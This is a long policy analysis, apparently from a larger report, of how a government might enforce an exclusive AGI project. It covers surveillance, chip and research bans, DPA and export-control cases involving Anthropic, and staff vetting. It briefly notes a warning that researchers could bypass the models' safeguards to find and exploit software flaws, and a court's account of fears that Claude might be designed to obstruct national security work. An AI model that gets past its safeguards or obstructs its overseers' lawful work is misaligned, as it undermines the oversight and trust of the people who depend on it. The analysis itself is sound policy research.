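Between 2023 and 2025, the number of foreign targets rose by 30 per cent while FBI search terms about Americans fell by 87 per cent. Rules can evidently restrain a surveillance system that is still growing. But if a later FBI director got Congress to relax those rules, the bureau could return to the old level of searching without building anything new.

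Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, its first lapse since 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). The surveillance continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had already approved another year of it, through March 2027, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* explains, and companies still had to comply. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme.

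The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (22 June 2026) explains that without a new law, once the existing approval ran out, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Two senior senators had already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An enforcement agency for AI could become just as hard to do without. An expiry date for its powers would force a debate but wouldn't guarantee that the agency stopped using them.

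### Alexander's defence of chip rules

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares chip rules to the rules on Xanax in reply to critics who called Plan A's chip controls a global panopticon. He separates the direct effect of a rule from the indirect effects of enforcing it. The American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, police searches of people in the street and violent cartels, whereas the rules on Xanax mostly create paperwork for factories, pharmacies, doctors and patients. Chip rules should be even easier to enforce, because chips are made in fewer factories, owned by bigger companies.

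Alexander also points out that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. Banks know whom their customers pay. OpenAI staff reviewed a user's violent messages to ChatGPT months before that person killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Plan A would reduce monitoring like OpenAI's, since it calls for consumer AI services not to retain users' data.

But Alexander concedes one real loss of freedom. After 2030, Plan A would ban new open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. Nobody would search private computers for old ones. Plan A would also require companies to publish their research, to keep the ban from concentrating power, but Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might keep the ban and drop that requirement. This is a milder version of the turnkey problem, because the safeguard is a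 separate rule that a government can repeal without lifting the ban.

The comparison with drug factories is convincing for large sites and specialised chips. H100s are far too expensive to be in anyone's phone or laptop. Their owners are mostly businesses, and Parshall notes that American law gives commercial customers less protection from searches than households. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips without learning much about anyone's private life.

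This defence would fail if ordinary computers could do dangerous training, because enforcers would then face something more like the cocaine trade. Police search people for cocaine because the supply doesn't pass through anywhere they can inspect. They can control Xanax fairly gently because the legal supply comes from a few factories, as the supply of AI chips does now. Even the Xanax rules reach ordinary people, since pharmacies have to record each customer's purchase in a database that doctors across the state can read.

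### When common hardware becomes dangerous

Police looking for cannabis growers have already used electricity data collected for billing. Sacramento's public utility gave them lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, about three times the load of a typical American home. In 2025 a county court ruled that the practice broke a state privacy law. Parshall cites the case as proof that utilities can find hidden loads, and leaves the privacy questions outside the study.

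Sixteen H100s would use about seven times Sacramento's limit, so enforcers looking for them could ignore nearly every home. A single H100 with cooling would add only about 1.6 kilowatts, bringing a typical house to an average of 2.8 kilowatts, which wouldn't have put it on Sacramento's list. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a job that needs sixteen chips today will need only one in about two and a half years. Electricity data would then be of little use, and enforcers would have to rely on internet traffic, monitoring software on people's computers, informants or house searches.

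Mass monitoring would also produce many false accusations. The United States has about 140 million homes with electricity meters. If a detector wrongly flagged one home in a thousand each year, it would flag about 140,000 innocent households. If there were 100 covert projects and the detector found them all, fewer than one in a thousand flagged homes would contain one. Police could narrow the list before searching anyone, but only by collecting more information about everyone on it.

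Scher and colleagues would already combine police work, intelligence gathering, sales records, electricity data, inspections and informants to find chips. They admit that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course is riskier. That judgment is reasonable while the search is for clusters of specialised chips. It would be much harder to defend if the search extended to gaming computers, since they think monitoring those would be morally undesirable.

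Redesigning consumer chips, as Plan A suggests, would be far less intrusive than watching what people do with their computers, but it wouldn't change the computers they already own. An enforcer that waited until those computers became dangerous would have to either tolerate some forbidden training or enter people's homes.

### When AI does the watching

Mass surveillance used to need a huge staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million employees.

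AI removes most of that cost. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day, an AI model priced at ten cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) could read a year of transcripts for less than a dollar. Reading everything Americans say would cost under $300 million a year, not counting recording and transcription. Alexander estimates that the price of using AI falls by about 98 per cent a year, so cost will soon hardly restrain a government that already has the recordings.

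Human staff also restrain a government because they can refuse orders or tell the public. Binney resigned, and Snowden exposed the telephone records programme. At OpenAI, about a dozen employees debated whether to report the Canadian user to the police before the company's leaders decided against it. That may have been the wrong decision, but people considered the case before making it. If software made the decision, officials could lower the threshold for everyone by changing a setting, without needing staff to agree in each case.

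The system Bostrom imagines uses human officers and supervises them. A ruler who wanted to hunt political opponents would have good reason to replace the officers with AI. Some engineers would still have to maintain the system, but they might never learn whom it was searching for.

Designers could train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, or have it send records of every search to outside auditors. Those safeguards would be strongest if several independent bodies had to approve any change to the software. A government that controlled the software alone could retrain the AI or cut off the auditors. An exclusive project would make such abuse harder to prevent, because the people trying to detect it would have no other source of equally capable AI.

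## Stopping private rivals and unapproved research at home

A government that finds a rival AI developer on its own territory still needs a lawful way to stop it. The United States could use several measures, but most would require a new act of Congress.

| Measure | Legal basis in the United States | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or compute cap | New act of Congress | Existing laws cover reporting and exports, not training at home |
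| Purchase or merger | Ordinary contracts, with antitrust approval | Owners can refuse |
| Compelled production | Defense Production Act | Makes companies produce things, not stop |
| Seizure | New act of Congress, apart from a narrow power over military orders | The government must pay the owners |
| Criminal ban on training or research | New act of Congress | Free speech and fair notice |

### Licences and compute caps

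A licensing law would make companies get permission before a large training run. A compute cap would go further and ban runs above a fixed size for everyone except the exclusive project. Congress could almost certainly pass either under its power to regulate commerce. It already requires licences for nuclear reactors and approval for new medicines.

The president has much less legal authority. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute, lets the government demand information from industry. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Biden's 2023 order used this power to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. But companies that have to report a training run don't need permission for it. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are also suspicious when a president finds a sweeping new power in an old,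 vague law. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

### The brief ban on Claude Fable

In June 2026 the government turned to export law, which was quicker. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone that night. The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable, though people called it a ban.

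Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that an earlier dispute with the Pentagon was the cause.

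The letter relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technology and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions since 2009, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

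The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the government allowed Fable's return only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

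So a single official could get a leading model taken off the market in one evening, without a hearing. But the letter only controlled access to finished models and didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one. Its rule about foreign staff could have done more damage if it had lasted, because a laboratory that has to keep many of its researchers away from its own models will struggle to improve them.

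### Buying the companies

A government could also buy its rivals or persuade them to merge. Competition law would normally forbid a merger that created a monopoly, but Congress could make an exception. The DPA already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement the government has approved.

Nationalising a leading AI company would be very expensive. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Most of the American debate about nationalisation has therefore focused on partial ownership.

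Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the shares of the large AI companies and put them in a wealth fund. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked to meet Sanders and told him that he supported public ownership but not a 50 per cent stake. The Trump administration had already acquired 10 per cent of the chip company Intel. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake in itself, worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt described this as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defended public stakes for their "civic dividends".

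Adam Thierer rejects both full nationalisation and these "soft" versions in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that societies discover which technologies work through competition, and that officials who own AI companies would end up choosing winners. Broad taxes and rules that apply to every company could address the same worries. Supporters of an exclusive project would reply that trial and error is a bad method when one error could kill everyone, but that supports safety rules rather than a monopoly.

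None of these stakes would create a monopoly. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government little say in what the company did. If the government owned half of every leading company, it could block their decisions and push them to merge, but new competitors could still appear. It would also lose money whenever it ordered a company it partly owned to stop.

### Making a company work for the government

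Title I, the strongest part of the DPA, lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, which it does routinely. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

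The Defense Production Act was designed to make companies produce things, so it is poorly suited to stopping them. It could still help a monopoly indirectly if a president ordered Nvidia and the cloud companies to serve the exclusive project first, which might leave its rivals short of chips without banning their work. But the act permits control of a civilian market only when a material is scarce and essential to defence, and when the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting normal supply. Its powers are also temporary. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the act was due to expire in December. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have already stretched it into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

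On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree.

Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon's legal case would depend on what it demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and the act's broad language might support that argument. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, that would look more like a new product, which the act doesn't clearly cover. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech by making it express values it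 rejects. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a New York judge refused to order Apple to help.

By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported, so no court had to decide. The administration instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept the company's products out of defence work. The Pentagon issued two versions of this label under different statutes, and Anthropic sued over both.

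In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of the government's measures against Anthropic. She said that the government could choose not to use Claude but seemed to be punishing the company for its criticism, DW reported. In August she ruled that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

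In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

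The Pentagon wanted more from Anthropic, so the dispute is only indirect evidence of how a government would shut down a company. But it suggests how officials could wear down a rival without outlawing its work. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat may be enough, even if the government would lose in court. Other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

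### Seizing a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president had no such power, because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress granted it. The government gave back the mills, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

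Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard test of presidential power. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Truman's position was weak because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it. The original DPA let the president requisition some property, but the administration thought the procedure too slow, and that part of the act expired in 1953. A surviving provision in the conscription law lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it would be hard to use against a company for training AI for itself.

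If Congress did authorise a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which usually means the market price. A ban is far cheaper: in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. A government could therefore avoid paying for a monopoly by outlawing its rivals and waiting for them to sell their chips. If it took the chips for its own project, their owners would have a much better claim to payment.

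Emergency economic powers would not supply the missing authority. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. It lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, so a president could use it to cut off an AI company's foreign investors or customers. It allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. The act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

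### How China could do it

China's government could act faster because courts there don't overrule the Communist Party and the party has committees inside large companies. Companies already need a security assessment before offering the public any AI service that could influence opinion. In July 2021 the authorities barred companies that taught school subjects from making a profit, which ruined a huge private tutoring industry almost immediately.

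A ban that is issued quickly can still be hard to enforce. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, and its visible share of the world's mining fell to almost nothing that summer. By early 2022 it was back to about a fifth, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. An authoritarian state had failed to stop people from running banned computers on its own electricity grid, although mining is easier to scatter and hide than AI training because it needs less communication between machines.

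### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The United States has made a whole technology a government monopoly once before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about making weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power was secret unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule covers an idea from the moment someone has it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Anyone who revealed such information in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

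Congress could do this without ruining an industry because hardly any existed. The government had paid for almost all the work through the wartime Manhattan Project, and companies such as General Electric went on running plants for it under contract. AI companies, by contrast, have private owners and more than a billion users. The atomic monopoly also applied only within the United States, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

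In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence. Secrecy had become less useful because both the Soviet Union and Britain now had the bomb. President Eisenhower had promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the government wanted American companies to build and sell power stations before others took the market. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and it owned the reactor fuel until 1964. Like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, the change depended on distinguishing power stations from bombs.

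The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, and critics thought this made it lenient. In 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. An AGI project that wrote its own safety rules would have the same conflict of interest and a stronger reason to keep rivals out.

### Why a compute cap needs limits on research

A cap on training would stop companies from building bigger models but not from finding ways to get more out of small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size, and MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored.

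Many ideas that work well in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and some of the most important methods show their full benefit only in big training runs. The inventors of those methods would need more chips, which would make them easier to detect. A compute cap therefore slows research as well as training, but it doesn't stop research entirely.

This is why Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well as limiting chips. The ban could cover better methods of training AI across scattered sites, for example, because these would help people evade the agreement. Other research, classed as controlled, would remain legal under supervision. The agreement leaves penalties to each country, but Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison.

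MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The estimate starts from the technical staff of frontier AI companies, who number in the thousands. Counting every software engineer and chip company employee would bring the total to tens of millions.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave, but calls this figure speculative. But the number of human experts could matter much less once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need only chips and a capable model, which it could copy freely.

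### Checking a research ban

Scher's paper lists 28 methods that could help enforce such a ban. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, obtain search warrants, or run sting operations in which an undercover officer pretends to recruit for an illegal project.

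Informants are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. Suppose each member of a covert team has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed within the year, while a team of ten has less than 10 per cent. If AI does most of the work, a covert project can keep its team small.

Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. To protect trade secrets, AI could read the companies' code and report only possible violations, but inspectors would need proof that it had checked everything. Regulators could require researchers to register their plans in advance and submit papers for approval. Several employees from different departments could also sign statements that no banned work was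 going on. These statements would be cheap but would not stop a determined cheat.

Scher also recommends checking the code for large training runs at monitored data centres. A covert team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would reveal the method by using it in a large run at one of these centres. Checking code doesn't help if the team has its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

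The paper warns that officials could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. It also deliberately leaves open what research a government should ban, which increases that danger. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and a ban on "research that leads towards superintelligence" would probably fail that test. A list of banned experiments would be fairer, but officials would have to update it constantly, and evaders could learn from it which ideas looked promising.

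### Free speech, secret inventions and published code

American law gives much less protection to experiments than to speech. The government already restricts research on dangerous germs and on human subjects, and a limit on experiments that use many AI chips could be lawful for similar reasons. Academic freedom protects scholars from political tests and censorship, but it doesn't give them a right to run any experiment they choose. A ban on publishing or discussing an idea is much harder to defend, especially if researchers need a censor's approval first.

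The US government has censored some inventors for decades under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the patent office order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if a government agency thinks publication would harm national security. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can claim compensation, but may go to prison if they disobey. The law would do little to stop AI research, because it generally applies only to people who seek a patent, and AI researchers can post their ideas online instead.

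The "born secret" rule reaches further, and the government tested it in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

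The case helps both supporters and opponents of a ban on AI research. A judge censored a magazine because the feared harm was large enough, and supporters of a ban would say the harm they fear is larger. But the secret came out within months anyway, and a new training method is usually easier to pass on than a bomb design. The method might fit in a few lines of code, and anyone with a handful of chips could check that it worked.

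In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel struck down the rules in 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court decided. Other courts have agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict what the code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

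A ban on publishing AI methods would face a serious constitutional challenge, though it might survive if it were narrow and the evidence of danger were strong. The government would weaken its case by using the same methods in an exclusive project, because it would have to argue that they were too dangerous for others to know but safe enough for its own staff to develop.

### Banning new open-weight models

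A ban on publishing the weights of new models might be easier to defend. People can read source code and learn an idea from it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court might treat a model more like a machine than a book. The question is unsettled, since researchers do learn from studying weights and a model can write political opinions.

The safety argument for banning open weights is that a company can add safeguards to a model it runs itself, as Anthropic did with Fable, but can't enforce them once anyone can download and alter the weights. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months. The argument against a ban is that open weights let people use AI without permission from a company or government, and leave no single point where a censor could cut everyone off.

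Alexander thinks Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 might be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. The latest such models cost over $100 million to train, and companies may not give models away if they cost $10 billion. But most open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would do little without China's help. The United States could stop its own companies from offering them, but people could still download the weights from abroad.

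Plan A's forecasters expect that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power. The plan's requirement that companies publish their research is meant to replace open weights. An exclusive project could not offer this substitute, because published research would help the rivals it was trying to stop.

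## Security clearances and loyalty tests for the project's staff

A government that stopped every outside rival would still have to worry about its own project's staff. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Researchers also remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and a physical search can't detect that knowledge.

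Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres in 2022 and 2023 while setting up his own AI company in China. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he would seem to be in the United States. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

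Staff can also leave openly and found a competitor. In 2021 a small group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became one of the world's leading AI developers within about three years. An exclusive project would employ most of the people who could do this again. Forethought adds that some security risks grow with the number of staff, so a project larger than the separate companies combined could be harder to protect than they were.

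### How a clearance works

The American security clearance is the obvious model for screening the project's staff. Applicants can't seek one on their own; a government agency has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains. Contractors' employees go through the same process as officials. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire on topics including debts, drug use, arrests and close foreign contacts.

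The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95 per cent of the background investigations. Its investigators compare the applicant's answers with official records and may interview the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance, using thirteen guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money and alcohol. Very few facts disqualify anyone automatically, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). Adjudicators consider the person's whole life, and hiding past drug use can do an applicant more harm than the drug use. But federal rules on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant, unlike a criminal defendant, doesn't get the benefit of the doubt.

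To see classified information, a person must have a clearance, need the information for their job, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments with stricter entry requirements, and some require a polygraph test. An AI project could use compartments to keep the team that prepares training data from learning how another team designs the model, and to let only a handful of people copy the model's weights.

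Officials used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances every five years. Automated checks now search records continuously for signs of trouble, such as an arrest, and DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The number of alerts from these checks awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

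Cleared staff must report foreign trips in advance and keep classified information secret for life. Congress bars people who held certain intelligence jobs from ever working for the governments of China, Russia and several other countries, and makes them wait 30 months before working for most other foreign governments. These rules would not stop a researcher from joining a private American rival, and California, home to most of the leading AI companies, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. An exclusive project would therefore need a new law, like MAGIC's proposed ban on similar work by former staff.

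Someone who loses a clearance can appeal, but usually only to a board or an administrative judge within the same agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts generally don't review the decision.

### How long clearances take

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported these average times for contractors' employees in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
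| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Across the government, the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases, which include top secret clearances, took about 148 days in early 2026, against a target of 75 days. The older statistics are unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 86 per cent of the timing data it analysed was inaccurate, and that much of what officials reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the waits.

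AI may speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes officials' attempts to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a person. But in September the federal cybersecurity agency still had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

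If the government took over the leading AI companies now, it would have to either stop most of the work for about eight months or let staff continue without clearances. That pause would be longer than the lead over the nearest Chinese company, which Scher and colleagues think is only about six months. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80 per cent of the workers agencies vet can already start after a preliminary check. In an AGI project, starting that early would let staff learn the secrets before their investigations were finished.

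### The spies the Manhattan Project missed

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided the work so strictly that most of the project's roughly 130,000 workers didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Counterintelligence officers investigated about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Yet at least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, and the officers caught none of them during the war.

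The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had belonged to the Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. The British security service knew of reports about his politics but cleared him because his work was valuable. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance without investigating him themselves. In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables that pointed to him.

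Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard, so he had little past to investigate. Within a year he offered his services to the Soviets. The US government learned about him from decrypted Soviet cables but never prosecuted him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read them. Hall later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, and an exclusive AGI project would give some of its staff the same motive.

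Stricter screening might have done more harm than good. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard on secret work because it wrongly thought that Fermi was a Fascist and Szilard was pro-German. They went on to design the first nuclear reactor. When Fermi started it up in December 1942, he was still an Italian citizen and the United States was at war with Italy.

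### The loyalty programme of 1947

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty check on every civilian employee of the federal government and every applicant for those jobs. The FBI compared their names with its files and investigated anyone it found something suspicious about. Loyalty boards then decided whether to dismiss them. Membership of an organisation on the attorney general's list of subversive groups counted against an employee, and the boards often refused to say who had made an accusation.

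By early 1953 officials had screened more than four million people under the US federal loyalty programme. They had dismissed or refused to hire between 500 and 600 for doubtful loyalty, and several thousand others had resigned or withdrawn their applications. A broader estimate, which runs to 1956 and includes cases under President Eisenhower's stricter rules, is 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. In 1950, after about three million checks, Seth Richardson, who chaired the programme's review board, told the Senate that the programme had found no cases of espionage.

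There were spies, though. In 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst who was passing files to the Soviets. It had identified her from decrypted cables that revealed what she had done, whereas the loyalty boards mostly asked what people believed and whom they knew. The boards' checks may have deterred some spies from applying, but nobody can count how many.

The programme could also be very unfair. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the government's employment service, lost her job in 1949 because unnamed informants called her a Communist. She denied it under oath. Richardson, who heard her appeal, admitted that he didn't know who the informants were. The Supreme Court split four to four over the case in 1951, which left her dismissal in place.

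### The Oppenheimer hearing

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, had many Communist friends and relatives. He had also lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. Groves knew about Oppenheimer's Communist ties but ordered him cleared in 1943 because he thought the project couldn't do without him. After the war, Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1949 he chaired a committee that opposed an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

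The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and the charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the next spring, the commission's lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers weren't allowed to see. The FBI had also tapped his conversations with his lawyers. The hearing board called him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, but dropped the hydrogen bomb charge and relied on his character and associations.

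In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. Groves had accepted most of the damaging facts when he needed Oppenheimer, but officials used them against Oppenheimer after he gave unwelcome advice. Any scientist who thought of opposing a weapon could see that the same might happen to them.

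### Why testing everyone finds so few spies

Even a fair and accurate test has trouble finding spies, because there are so few of them. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes ten spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The researchers considered this better than real polygraphs were likely to achieve in screening. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails:

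| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Avoid false accusations | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the first setting, only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about one in 200. At the second, the share rises to about one in 20, but most of the spies pass.

An AGI project with 2,000 staff and two spies would have the same problem on a smaller scale, and missing one spy might be enough to end the monopoly. The sensitive setting would flag about 320 loyal employees and have a 36 per cent chance of missing at least one spy. The stricter setting would flag only about eight loyal employees, but that chance would rise to 96 per cent.

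Doctors deal with this problem by giving patients who test positive a second, more accurate test. The National Research Council found that no such test existed for lying. It recommended treating a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, and warned that trained spies might be able to lie without failing. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

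Polygraphs have some value because people who believe in them may confess or decide not to apply. But managers who believe in them can become careless about other precautions, and fear of a false result can drive skilled people away.

### The foreign researchers an American project would need

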